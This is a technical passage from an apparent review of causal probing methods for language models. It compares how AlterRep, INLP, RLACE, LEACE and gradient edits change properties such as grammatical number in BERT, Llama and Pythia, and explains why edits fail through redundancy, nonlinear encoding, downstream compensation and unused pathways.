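The clause-boundary effect in BERT occurred in layers 5 to 8, where gradient edits were more reliable for number. This fits the suspicion that AlterRep changed only part of the clause-boundary encoding, but the evidence is indirect because the benchmark did not test clause boundaries. A low reliability score in the earlier layers would not prove that linear edits are useless there either, since Hao and Linzen's linear edits worked well in some of those layers. But they edited the subject, while the benchmark edits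 the masked verb, whose hidden state may not yet contain the subject's number.

### Llama and Pythia-70M

Khorasani and colleagues applied the same measures to two other next-word models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, and edited only the last layer. They used the Wikipedia sentences and 12 sets of sentence pairs from the CausalGym benchmark. The sentences in each pair differ in one property. For example, "John walked because" should continue with "he", and "Jane walked because" with "she". For AlterRep, they used 32 directions and an α of 0.1 or 0.5.

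The table gives AlterRep's completeness (C), selectivity (S) and reliability (R) for the Wikipedia sentences and five of the CausalGym sets.

| Property | Llama C | Llama S | Llama R | Pythia C | Pythia S | Pythia R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject number, Wikipedia | 0.949 | 0.654 | 0.774 | 0.995 | 0.323 | 0.488 |
| Subject number, with prepositional phrase | 0.950 | 0.868 | 0.907 | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.505 |
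| Subject number, with object relative clause | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| Number of a reflexive pronoun, with prepositional phrase | 0.990 | 0.654 | 0.788 | 0.545 | 0.884 | 0.674 |
| Gender of a pronoun | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Displaced phrase, with prepositional phrase | 0.810 | 0.739 | 0.773 | 0.510 | 0.458 | 0.478 |

AlterRep changed the target property thoroughly in Llama. Its completeness was about 0.95 on the Wikipedia sentences and on agreement across a prepositional phrase, and at least 0.81 on every CausalGym set. The results for Pythia-70M were much less consistent.

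Two of the reliability scores for Pythia, 0.488 and 0.505, are similar but reflect different failures. In the Wikipedia sentences, the edit changed the subject's number almost perfectly but badly disturbed the bystander. In the sentences with a prepositional phrase, it scored only mediocrely on both measures. The first failure may be related to the model's size, since 32 directions make up about 6% of Pythia-70M's hidden state but less than 1% of Llama's. A researcher could not tell from reliability alone whether to make the edit weaker or look for better directions.

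For Pythia, AlterRep probably worked in only one direction in four of the 12 CausalGym sets, where its completeness was exactly 0.5000. Each sentence pair supplies one edit in each direction. If the validation probe classified every edited state as plural, for example, all the edits towards plural would succeed, all those towards singular would fail, and the average would be exactly one half. Completeness would also be 0.5 if the probe gave both classes equal probability, but a trained classifier is unlikely to do that exactly every time.

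Khorasani and colleagues report that most of their probes were more than 90% accurate, but that accuracy fell to about 70% for the editing probes in some Pythia tasks. The low accuracy made AlterRep and the gradient edits unstable. They then improved accuracy by moving some sentences from the probes' internal validation set to their training set. Some of Pythia's low scores may still reflect poor probes more than a flaw in how AlterRep moves the state.

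Weak probes may not explain all of AlterRep's low completeness scores. FGSM also relies on a trained probe, yet its completeness in Pythia was 1.000 for pronoun gender and 0.998 for agreement across a prepositional phrase, where AlterRep scored 0.500. The validation probes could therefore detect a successful edit in both directions. FGSM's probe may have been better than the linear probes INLP found, or the property may not have been linear enough for AlterRep, but the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

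### Scores that look better than they are

The perfect selectivity scores in CausalGym are suspect. As the bystander there, Khorasani and colleagues used the most recent preposition in the last 12 tokens rather than the number of another noun. They sorted it into five classes: none, "of", "in", "with" or "by", and other. If every sentence in a set lacks a preposition, as "John walked because" does, a bystander probe can learn to predict "none" every time, and almost no edit will change its prediction.

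This would explain why all four methods had a selectivity of 1.0000 in both models for pronoun gender, for agreement across an object relative clause and for two other sets. With selectivity fixed at 1, an edit that fails half the time still has a reliability of 0.667. The sets with prepositional phrases are more informative, although their bystander is still a rough label for a word in the prompt, not a grammatical property that competes with the target.

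Some of the printed numbers are also wrong. For the displaced phrases in Pythia, the paper reports a reliability of 0.478 for AlterRep, but AlterRep's completeness and selectivity give 0.483. Two tables give different reliabilities for PGD on the Wikipedia sentences in Pythia, 0.609 and 0.469, and the row with 0.469 is identical to PGD's row for Llama. AlterRep's scores on the Wikipedia sentences are the same in both tables and match the reliability formula.

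The two studies also rank the methods differently. On the Wikipedia sentences, Khorasani and colleagues measured a reliability in Llama of 0.774 for AlterRep, compared with 0.424 for FGSM and 0.469 for PGD, which are both gradient edits. Canby and colleagues found gradient edits ahead in every next-word model they tested. Tuning may be part of the reason. Canby and colleagues tried 29 values of ε between 0.005 and 5, and the best for BERT was 0.112. Khorasani and colleagues list only 0.5, 1 and 10. Hidden states have different scales in different models, so a good value for BERT may not suit Llama, but a search with only three values could easily miss the best one.

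### Is the comparison with erasure fair?

In BERT, AlterRep's reliability was 0.835 and INLP's was 0.464, even though both used the same linear classifiers. Almost all of the difference comes from completeness, since INLP was slightly more selective. Canby and colleagues argue in an early version of their paper that the benchmark favours neither kind of edit. They reason that if INLP removed the subject's number, the validation probe should give singular and plural similar probabilities.

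Requiring erasure to leave the probe's probability near 0.5 is sensible for the model's own use of the state, but it is harder to achieve than a counterfactual edit. For a completeness of at least 0.9, a counterfactual edit needs the probe to give the new value a probability of at least 0.9, which means log-odds above 2.2. Erasure needs a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, which means log-odds between −0.2 and 0.2. Overshooting doesn't reduce a counterfactual edit's completeness, but even a small deviation from zero log-odds in either direction reduces erasure's.

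Erased states also have no natural counterpart. A validation probe is trained on hidden states from real sentences, in which the subject is always singular or plural. A successful counterfactual edit towards plural should produce a state similar to the plural ones in the training data. That data contains no states without number, so the probe's output for one may be arbitrary. If the probe still predicts singular or plural with confidence after erasure, INLP could have left information behind, or the prediction could be an arbitrary response to unfamiliar input.

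Even after perfect erasure, a good probe might not assign equal probabilities to singular and plural. Canby and colleagues kept the original proportions of singular and plural subjects in the validation probes' training data. If 70% of those subjects were singular, a probe with no evidence could reasonably give singular a probability of 0.7, and perfect erasure would then have a completeness of only 0.6. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier without evidence should fall back on the label frequencies, but they treat the validation probe as a measure of what the hidden state encodes, for which equal probabilities are the better ideal.

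INLP's average of 0.331 is also hard to interpret by itself. The probe could have given one value a probability of about 0.83 in every sentence, or a probability of 1 in about two-thirds of the sentences and 0.5 in the rest. The score doesn't depend on whether the more probable value is the original one. If the probe classified erased plural states as singular, completeness would be just as low as if it still classified them as plural, although these results would mean very different things for an experiment.

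Better erasure methods might narrow the gap. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that mean projection and LEACE remove information in a more targeted way than INLP. But RLACE, which had a similar aim, did no better than INLP in the BERT benchmark, so it is uncertain how much better methods would help. The Pythia results already show that replacing a value is not always more reliable than removing it, even by a measure that seems to put erasure at a disadvantage.

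### What a validation probe can miss

Training the editing and validation probes on separate sentences prevents a validation probe from repeating the editing probes' mistakes on particular examples. But the two kinds of probe are still not fully independent, because they learn the same labels from the same layer of the same model, in sentences from the same source. If one encoding of number is much easier to find than another, both may rely on the easier one. An edit that reversed only that encoding would then seem complete, even if later layers also used the other.

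A tougher test could be to train a new probe to recover the original value from the edited states. If the probe did better than chance, the edit must have left some trace of that value. Canby and colleagues object to a related test in earlier work of whether a model could learn to use a property again after it was erased. They point out that causal probing concerns what an existing model already does, without further training. A trace that only a new classifier can find may have no effect on the verb.

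Their objection is sound, but a validation probe is also a new classifier, and its predictions may not match how the model uses the state. Khorasani and colleagues argue against ever training validation probes on edited states, because a probe should detect what the model encodes, not learn to adjust to the edit. This is a good reason to exclude edited states from probe training in the main test. A fresh probe trained on edited states would test separately whether the original value is still there.

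Selectivity is the weaker of the two measures because each experiment checks only one bystander. An edit could change the tense, the meaning of the sentence or its clause boundaries without affecting the score. In an extreme case, an edit could replace the whole hidden state with one from a random sentence whose subject has the desired number. Nothing of the original sentence would remain at that position, but completeness would be close to 1. If the bystander were singular half the time, the new state would match the original bystander value in about half the cases, so selectivity would be about 0.5 and reliability about 0.67. This would beat every gradient edit in BERT's last layer.

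FGSM's selectivity of 0.399 is below one half, which suggests that the edit often pushed the bystander towards the other value rather than just blurring it. A possible cause is that the two nouns were correlated in the editing probes' training data.

Canby and colleagues note that their framework can include any number of bystander properties. The formula averages over them, so severe damage to one could be hidden if the edit barely changes the others. Reporting a separate score for each would be safer. Sentence pairs allow another check, which doesn't require a list of properties. After editing "the boy with the keys" towards plural, a researcher can compare the result with the model's hidden state for "the boys with the keys". Any difference that matters to later layers should show up in the model's predictions, even if it involves a property nobody thought to probe. This check isn't available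 for erasure, because English has no version of "boy" without grammatical number.

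## Why can part of the property survive the edit?

AlterRep changes only the components of a hidden state that its probes use. The property's old value can therefore survive in directions that INLP missed, or in a nonlinear pattern that linear probes cannot capture. Later layers can also restore it, even if the edit was initially complete. These causes need different remedies, but a researcher can't tell which one occurred just from seeing that the model's verb didn't change.

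### Weaker copies in other directions

INLP's first probe can leave a usable copy of the property behind because the copy is redundant. Suppose again that the class averages are (2, 1) for plural subjects and (−2, −1) for singular ones, and that the second coordinate is half the first plus some independent noise. The second coordinate then adds no information about grammatical number to the first, so the best weight vector is w = (1, 0). If the variation around the averages is normally distributed, with variance 2 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the added noise, the first coordinate alone identifies the number 92% of the time, and the second alone identifies it 84% of the time.

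With m = 1 and α = 1, AlterRep turns (2, 1) into (−2, 1), and any later neuron that depends on the second coordinate still receives the plural value. A second round of INLP would find the copy of the property in that coordinate. But a real hidden state has hundreds of coordinates, and some copies may remain when the researcher stops after m rounds.

Adding rounds has a drawback, because later directions carry less of the property. *Null It Out* reported better word-similarity scores after INLP removed gender from GloVe, and *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* traced the improvement to the number of projections. A single projection along the difference between the class averages gave a correlation with human judgements of 0.373, compared with 0.489 for INLP, but adding random projections eliminated the difference. Removing arbitrary directions would therefore have some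 of the same effects on the space as INLP's extra rounds. Directions that carry little of the property are a bigger problem for AlterRep than for erasure. Erasure sets the component along such a direction to zero, whereas AlterRep with α = 4 pushes every state to the same side of it, at four times the original distance.

### Dropout probes

*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme case of redundancy, in which a hidden state contains two identical copies of some syntactic information. The probe uses one copy and the model uses the other. An edit based on the probe then changes only the copy that the model doesn't use, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model doesn't use syntax.

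A linear probe with the usual penalty on large weights would avoid this particular problem. Splitting a weight of 1 equally between two identical copies reduces the squared penalty from 1 to 0.5, so the probe would use both. Noisy, unequal copies like those in the example above are harder to detect.

To test whether BERT stores syntax redundantly, Tucker and colleagues split its 768-number hidden states at layer 4 into two halves. They trained a neural network to estimate how much information each half carries about a word's depth in the sentence's parse tree. The estimates were 2.2 nats (a unit of information) for the first half, 2.6 for the second, and only 2.7 for the whole state. If the halves carried no overlapping information, the whole would carry at least 4.8 nats. These estimates are lower bounds, but underestimation probably doesn't explain the gap, because word depth would need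 more than 120 different values to carry 4.8 nats. The measurement includes nonlinear dependence, so the overlapping information need not be linear.

Their remedy is a dropout probe. During training, its first layer sets a random subset of the hidden state's numbers to zero, with a new subset for every batch. Because any one copy of the information may be missing, the probe learns to use all of them. The rest of the probe is a small nonlinear network that predicts either each word's depth in the parse tree or the distances between words. To edit a sentence, the researchers switch the dropout off and adjust the hidden states by gradient descent until the probe predicts a different parse.

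Tucker and colleagues tested this on ambiguous sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall". BERT should prefer "were" if "the girl and the dog" is the subject of the missing verb, and "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause. Edits with ordinary depth probes had little or no effect on this choice. When the probes used a dropout rate of 0.4, the edits clearly moved probability towards the verb form that fitted the chosen parse. They also tested a version of BERT trained to answer questions, for which earlier work had found no sign that syntax mattered. In that model, depth probes with any amount of dropout had larger effects than those without it, in all three types of ambiguous sentence.

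Dropout made the probes less accurate, so the larger effects did not come from better parsing. The edits may have been larger, since the researchers ran each one until the probe's loss reached a set target, however far the state had to move. But larger edits alone wouldn't push the verb towards "were" for one parse and "was" for the other.

Redundancy does not explain every null result. In two versions of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no edit shifted the predictions by more than one percentage point, whatever the dropout rate. These models answered "yes" to every test prompt, so they may have been too confident for an edit to have a visible effect.

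Dropout would be awkward to add to INLP because setting some of a training example's numbers to zero can reintroduce a component along an earlier weight vector. The new weight vector might then not be orthogonal to the earlier ones, so a researcher would have to remove the earlier directions from each new weight vector after training.

### Why removing the best predictor is not enough

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022), which introduced RLACE, found that removing the direction that best predicts a property can remove almost none of the property. Ravfogel and his colleagues compressed BERT's representations of short biographies to 300 numbers each, erased gender from them, and then trained new linear classifiers to predict gender and profession. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

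| Method | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| RLACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

RLACE needed only one direction to remove the property, while INLP needed about 100, a third of the space, and made the prediction of professions worse. In GloVe, RLACE reduced prediction of the property to chance with one direction, but INLP had not done so after 20.

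RLACE trains a classifier and a projection against each other. The classifier learns to predict gender, and the projection, which may remove only a fixed number of directions, learns to make even the best prediction as poor as possible. INLP optimises only the prediction, and it tests how well a new classifier would do after the removal only by starting another round.

For linear regression, the difference can be written down exactly. Let X be a table with one hidden state per row, and y the list of labels. INLP removes the direction of the best predictor,

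(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

but Ravfogel, Twiton and their co-authors prove that the best direction to remove is Xᵀy. In the two-coordinate example, the first formula gives the direction (1, 0) and the second gives (2, 1). The factor (XᵀX)⁻¹ accounts for overlap between coordinates. It is useful for prediction, because a redundant copy adds nothing, but it also makes INLP overlook that copy. INLP is optimal for some other objectives, such as removing the directions with the greatest variance.

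Part of the property can also survive because INLP often uses support vector machines. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* explains that an SVM sets its boundary according to the points in each class that are closest to the other class. Points further inside have no influence, so the class averages may still be far apart after the projection.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that a linear probe trained with a convex loss can do no better than a constant guess if, and only if, all classes have the same average state. By Jensen's inequality, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss on that class's average state, so a constant guess does at least as well when the averages are equal. Conversely, if no linear probe beats a constant guess under the standard cross-entropy loss, the averages must be equal.

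For a property with two values, it is therefore enough to remove one direction, the difference between the two averages. RLACE has to search for this direction.

The rule also gives a quick way to check a linear edit. The researcher computes the average nullspace part h_N for each class, using sentences that were not used to train the probes, and measures the distance between the averages. In the example with m = 1, the original averages are 4.5 apart and the nullspace averages are 2 apart, so 45% of the distance survives. A gap clearly larger than sampling error means that linear information remains and more directions, or better ones, could capture it.

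### Nonlinear encoding

Even if the averages coincide, the old value may remain in a form that no choice of linear directions can fix. Suppose plural subjects have a first coordinate of 2 and a second near 0, while singular subjects have a first coordinate of −2 and a second near 3 or −3, equally often. The average states are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so INLP finds w = (1, 0). After it removes the first coordinate, both classes average zero and new probes fall to chance, so INLP appears to have finished even though the second coordinate still distinguishes the classes.

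AlterRep then changes a plural state from (2, 0.1) to (−2, 0.1). A real singular state would be close to (−2, 3) or (−2, −3). Two neurons, one active when the second coordinate is positive and the other when it is negative, can together compute that coordinate's distance from zero. The edit leaves this distance at 0.1, which still indicates a plural.

Adding the second coordinate to the rowspace would not help, because reflection preserves distance from the boundary and α only scales it. With α = 1, the edit could change 0.1 to −0.1, which is just as close to zero. With α = 4, it would only reach −0.4. In the other direction, also with α = 4, an edit meant to make (−2, 3) plural would produce (8, 12), which is further from zero than any real state.

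Even a flat boundary can beat chance when a trained linear probe does not. A cut-off of 1.5 on the second coordinate would label half the singular states and none of the plural ones as singular, which is 75% correct if the classes are equally common. Logistic regression still gives that coordinate no weight, because the theorem from *LEACE* applies to the loss that training minimises, not to the accuracy of a particular cut-off.

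AlterRep leaves h_N unchanged, so it cannot affect any classifier that uses only h_N, even a nonlinear one. The sizes of the rowspace components can also reveal the old value. If plural states typically scored 2 on some probe and singular states scored −6, the negative edit with α = 1 would move the plural states to −2 and leave the singular states at −6, so the two groups would still be easy to tell apart.

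Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Representation Surgery*, 2024) prove that the smallest edit that moves one class's average onto the other's adds the same vector to every state in the class. This leaves the covariance (how the coordinates vary together) and all higher-order statistics unchanged. If the classes differ in these statistics, a nonlinear classifier can still use the difference.

They tested how much this matters in practice with classifiers that predict a person's profession from a biography. For each profession, they compared how often the classifier recognised men and women correctly, and they combined the differences into one score. In BERT, matching the averages lowered the score only from 0.155 to 0.141, but matching the covariance as well lowered it to 0.093. The corresponding figures for Llama2-7b were 0.143, 0.139 and 0.085. In GPT-2, matching the averages achieved most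 of the reduction, from 0.168 to 0.094, and matching the covariance as well lowered the score only to 0.070. How much survives a purely linear edit therefore varies between models, even for the same property and texts.

These profession classifiers were linear apart from the softmax at the end, but that can be enough nonlinearity for a classifier with several labels to use what is left of the property. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example with four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, where opposite quadrants share a value of the property. Both values have the same average, so a linear probe for the property learns nothing. A classifier with four labels and the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) can still identify the quadrant, so its predicted label reveals the erased property. At the point (1, 1),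 for example, the scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0, and the classifier predicts the first label.

This corrects the argument, made in earlier work on INLP and amnesic probing, that a model's output layer could not recover erased information because it is linear. Each score is a linear function of the hidden state, but choosing the highest of many scores is not a linear operation. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell prove that the leak is impossible with only two labels, provided that the classifiers output one of two fixed probabilities depending on which side of the boundary the hidden state falls. Comparing "is" with "are" resembles this two-label case, unlike choosing among all the words in a vocabulary.

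Nonlinear traces of a property are easy to find after a linear edit. After RLACE removed one direction from GloVe, two kinds of nonlinear classifier still identified a word's gender association with more than 90% accuracy. A projection along the difference between averages left accuracy at 81.6%, close to the level after INLP. Removing more linear directions evidently does little to reduce what nonlinear classifiers can detect.

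*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) treats linear and nonlinear removal as separate goals. Its method learns a projection that makes the whole distribution of states similar for each value of the property. This does not guarantee equal averages, so linear classifiers may still be able to predict the property. The paper therefore first applies a version of the LEACE projection, then the nonlinear method.

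Whether language models use such nonlinear traces is less certain. Belrose and colleagues suggest that fundamentally nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary, citing research that describes networks as storing features in linear subspaces. Benchmark results from Canby and colleagues suggest otherwise for BERT's earlier layers. The best balance of completeness and selectivity at any BERT layer came from two of their gradient edits, PGD and FGSM, at layer 4. They argue that a nonlinear encoding can remain useful in early layers because many nonlinear steps follow, while the last layer has to make the information available to a nearly direct readout. However, gradient edits can also reach linear copies that INLP missed, so their advantage is only indirect evidence of nonlinear encoding.

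Training two new probes on h_N, one linear and one nonlinear, can distinguish the explanations. If both recover the old value, linear copies remain. If only the nonlinear probe does, more INLP rounds are unlikely to help. A gradient edit through the nonlinear probe can then test whether the model uses the remaining information.

### Later layers can bring the old value back

Later layers can restore a property even after an edit has completely changed it at one layer. Each layer adds updates to the hidden state, and some carry information from unedited positions, especially when redundant cues have spread the property over several tokens. Suppose an edit changes a coordinate from 2 to −2, making a plural state singular. If two later attention heads each copy plural information from the subject and add 1.5 to the coordinate, it ends at +1 and indicates plural again.

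One remedy is to repeat the intervention at each layer. Belrose and colleagues propose "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE to each layer's hidden states in turn, so it can remove information that one layer restores before the next receives it. One could repeat AlterRep in the same way, with separate probes for each layer, but the unwanted changes would also add up.

Later layers may also counteract a change without taking the old value from another position. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the output of one attention layer at a time and found that another layer often made up for part of the loss. They also found that late feed-forward layers normally reduce the score of the model's most likely next word. The compensation occurred even though the models were trained without dropout, which makes a model cope with missing parts during training.

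*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the finding to single attention heads and to ordinary training text. The compensation was imperfect and varied between heads. Part of it came from a small set of "erasure" neurons in later layers, which normally cancel some of what earlier components contribute. When an ablation removes that contribution, these neurons cancel less, so the output loses less than expected.

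Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this is the general mechanism, and that models do not react to the intervention at all. They tested how Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B judged whether simple factual statements were true or false. In each model they identified one or two "core" neurons that carried much of the answer. They then set these neurons to different points between their values for a true statement and a matching false one.

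The dose, λ, sets the neuron's value. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it has the value halfway between its values for the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has its value for the opposite statement. Setting λ = 0 removes the difference between the statements, which resembles erasure, while setting λ = −1 resembles a counterfactual edit.

A complete swap of the core neurons did not reverse the answers on average. The total preference for the correct answer, summed over the true and false statements, fell by 53% to 57% across the four models, including from 7.8 to 3.7 in Llama and from 9.5 to 4.4 in Gemma. The rest of the network still pushed the output toward the original answer, even though the core neurons now carried the opposite value.

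For each later unit r, such as a neuron, the researchers measured how much it contributed to the original answer at each dose. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

contribution of r = own contribution + γ × λ.

The slope γ is a fixed property of the unit. If it is negative, the unit is a "counterweight" that opposes the core neurons. For example, a counterweight with γ = −1 and no contribution of its own adds −1 in the normal run, 0 after erasure and +1 after a full swap. It seems to compensate for the edit, but the same slope produces all three values.

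Of 81 later units that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at the half doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The contributions didn't stay flat and then rise, as they would have if the units switched on only after damage. But the researchers selected units whose effects on words related to truth or falsity were easy to identify, so the proportion of counterweights may not apply to whole networks. They also tested only one task, at one position. In GPT-2 Small, on a name-identification task, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

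If the same rule applies to AlterRep, downstream components counteract a counterfactual edit twice as much as an erasure, because the edit moves the signal twice as far. They would still cancel the same share of the effect. A weak effect on the verb would then reflect how much the model normally depends on the edited component after downstream responses are included, and calling this "repair" would be misleading.

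Counterweights that cancel much of an edit with α = 1 might cancel a smaller share of one with the usual α = 4. If the two values of the property lie at equal distances from the boundary, AlterRep with edit strength α corresponds to a dose of −α, so α = 4 is far outside the range where the straight line holds. Ahmad and colleagues found that the counterweights' response levels off beyond a full swap. Their result may not apply to AlterRep, though, because they edited individual neurons and not an INLP subspace.

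Layer 12 is the last layer of BERT, so no later layer can restore the property after an edit there. Canby and colleagues found that editing the masked verb at this layer with AlterRep lowered agreement accuracy from 98.6% to nearly zero at most edit strengths. This fits the idea that later layers weaken earlier edits, but the drop may also occur because the directions in layer 12 are closer to the choice of verb form.

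Validation probes at every layer after the edit can show whether the old value returns. If the first probe detects the new value and a probe two layers later detects the old one, something in between has restored it. The researcher can then repeat the edit at every position. If the old value no longer returns, it was probably coming from other tokens. If it still returns, the researcher can look for counterweights, starting with the model's weights. In the four models that Ahmad and colleagues tested, later units whose input weights overlapped more with the core neurons' output tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

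## Does the output change because of the property or something else?

Suppose an edit meant to turn a singular subject plural makes a model switch from "is" to "are". We can conclude that the model uses the subject's number to choose the verb only if the edit changed nothing else that affects the verb and the edited directions also influence the verb in ordinary runs. The edited state should also resemble states the model normally produces, since the model's response to a very unusual state may reveal little about its ordinary behaviour. A linear edit can violate any of these conditions and still change the verb as predicted.

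### The classifier's direction and the difference between classes

The weight vector that best separates two classes can include coordinates in which the classes do not differ at all.

Suppose the average plural state is (1, 0) and the average singular state is (−1, 0). In both classes, each coordinate has a variance of 1 and the covariance between them is 0.8, so states with a high first coordinate tend to have a high second one. The second coordinate could encode whether a nearby noun is singular or plural, which also affects the first coordinate. By itself, the second coordinate doesn't indicate the subject's number, because its average is zero in both classes.

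If the variation is normally distributed, the best linear probe is proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the averages, where Σ is the covariance matrix:

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], so w ∝ (1, −0.8).

The second coordinate gets a negative weight because it shows how much of the first is leakage. Subtracting it raises the probe's accuracy from 84% to 95%, so the weight makes sense for classification. But an edit along w changes the second coordinate too. Since w has a squared length of 1.64, the mirror image of the average plural state is

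(1, 0) − 2 × (1 / 1.64) × (1, −0.8) ≈ (−0.22, 0.98).

The first coordinate moves only 61% of the way to the singular average, while the second rises by almost a full standard deviation, so the edited state now represents the nearby noun as more plural. In a model where attractors can cause agreement errors, this would push the verb back towards the plural and hide part of the edit's effect. If the covariance were −0.8 instead, the edited state would represent the nearby noun as more singular, and the researcher would attribute to the subject a change that came partly from the attractor.

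Larger values of α make the problem worse. The last column of the table gives the distance from the singular average in standard deviations, accounting for the correlation between coordinates (the Mahalanobis distance).

| Edit | Resulting state | Distance from singular average |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 3.3 |
| α = 1 | (−0.22, 0.98) | 1.0 |
| α = 2 | (−0.83, 1.46) | 2.2 |
| α = 4 | (−2.05, 2.44) | 5.6 |

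At α = 4, the usual strength for AlterRep, a plural state is further from the singular average after the edit than before it.

A second round of INLP fixes this only on average. It finds the direction (0.8, 1), and using both directions with α = 1 moves the average plural state exactly to (−1, 0). But a plural state at (1, 1) moves to (−1, −1). Because the two directions fill the whole plane, the edit now reverses the nearby noun's number along with the subject's.

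The mirror image depends on right angles, and it isn't obvious that ordinary right angles mean anything in a hidden state. Park, Choe and Veitch point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023) that applying an invertible linear map to a model's final hidden states, and a compensating map to its word vectors, can change the angles while leaving every prediction the same. They propose measuring angles with a "causal inner product", which puts properties at right angles if they can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender. They estimate it from the covariance of the model's word vectors.

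A similar correction works in the example. If we use Σ to define right angles, the reflection across the same boundary moves along Σw = (0.36, 0), the direction of the difference between the averages. It takes (1, 0) to (−1, 0) and never changes the second coordinate. The correction borrows only the general idea from Park et al., because Σ here describes hidden states within a class rather than the vocabulary.

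### When the labels are correlated

Moving a hidden state along the difference between the averages doesn't isolate the labeled property if another property is correlated with the labels. If plural subjects in the training data often have plural nouns near them, the averages will differ in both properties.

A probe may use the nearby noun even when the subject's own features identify its number perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the closest training examples. Such a probe will give the irrelevant features some weight if they separate the classes among those closest examples.

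For example, let the first coordinate give the subject's number exactly and the second give the nearby noun's. Suppose the states closest to the boundary are (1, 0.5) for plural and (−1, −0.5) for singular. A probe with w = (1, 0) has a margin of 1. Tilting it to (0.89, 0.45) increases the margin to 1.12, so training selects the tilted probe. A state at (3, −1), with a plural subject and a singular noun nearby, breaks the correlation between the two numbers but is too far from the boundary to affect the result. AlterRep with α = 1 moves this state to (−1, −3). This makes the subject singular, as intended, but also triples the value for the nearby noun.

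Kumar and colleagues also prove that the first round of INLP damages the irrelevant features in this situation, and that later rounds cannot repair them.

The experiments started with classifiers that did not use the property, because it never varied in the training data. Removing it should therefore have had no effect. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of words like "no" and "never". INLP eventually reduced this classifier to chance accuracy at every level of correlation between the task label and the property label except zero. On two sets of tweets, where the property was the author's gender or race, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the labels were correlated.

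Stopping INLP early can also make a classifier depend on a property it previously ignored. In a synthetic dataset, a classifier detected number words such as "fifteen", and INLP was used to remove sentence length. When the labels for the two agreed 80% of the time, the classifier's accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds. If INLP stopped there, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predictions by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had ignored length. Under amnesic probing, the drop in accuracy would count as evidence that the original classifier used sentence length.

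Canby and colleagues reply that this evidence concerns erasure, not counterfactual edits. This is true of the experiments and of the theorem on repeated projection. But the probe tilts before any edit, and AlterRep gets its directions from the same kind of probe. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that other methods based on probes will fail in similar ways. It is still unclear how much the tilt affects AlterRep, because it is only one possible cause of the method's imperfect selectivity.

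Balancing the training data is a sensible but incomplete precaution. Two properties can be independent across a dataset and still be correlated among the few examples closest to the boundary, and those examples determine a maximum-margin probe.

### Activating a pathway the model does not use

An edit can also produce the predicted output through a part of the network that plays no role in ordinary runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes the output as

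0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x.

The first number does not affect the output. The second would, but it is always zero. The input affects the output only through the third.

Their edit replaces a state's component along one direction with the component from another input. Take the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which leaves out the third number. If the original input is 1 and the other is 5, the edit changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for the other input, which makes the direction seem to carry x, but it matches only because the edit transfers the difference between the inputs from the first number, which doesn't affect the output, to the second, which is normally inactive.

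Makelov and his co-authors found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, with the same kind of sentence about Mary and John as Schiffman used. The model uses the order of the two names to find the right one. The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries this information. This method trains a direction by gradient descent until swapping the component along it changes the output as intended. They searched once inside the feed-forward network of a middle layer and once in the hidden state after that layer.

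Earlier work had found that this feed-forward network contributes little to the task. The network computes 3,072 internal numbers and maps them to an update of 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the internal dimensions cannot affect anything later. For the hidden state, the researchers treated a dimension as disconnected if it has no effect on three attention heads that are important for the task. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name and how often the model predicted the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

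| What the edit replaces | Feed-forward: preference lost | Feed-forward: answers flipped | Hidden state: preference lost | Hidden state: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

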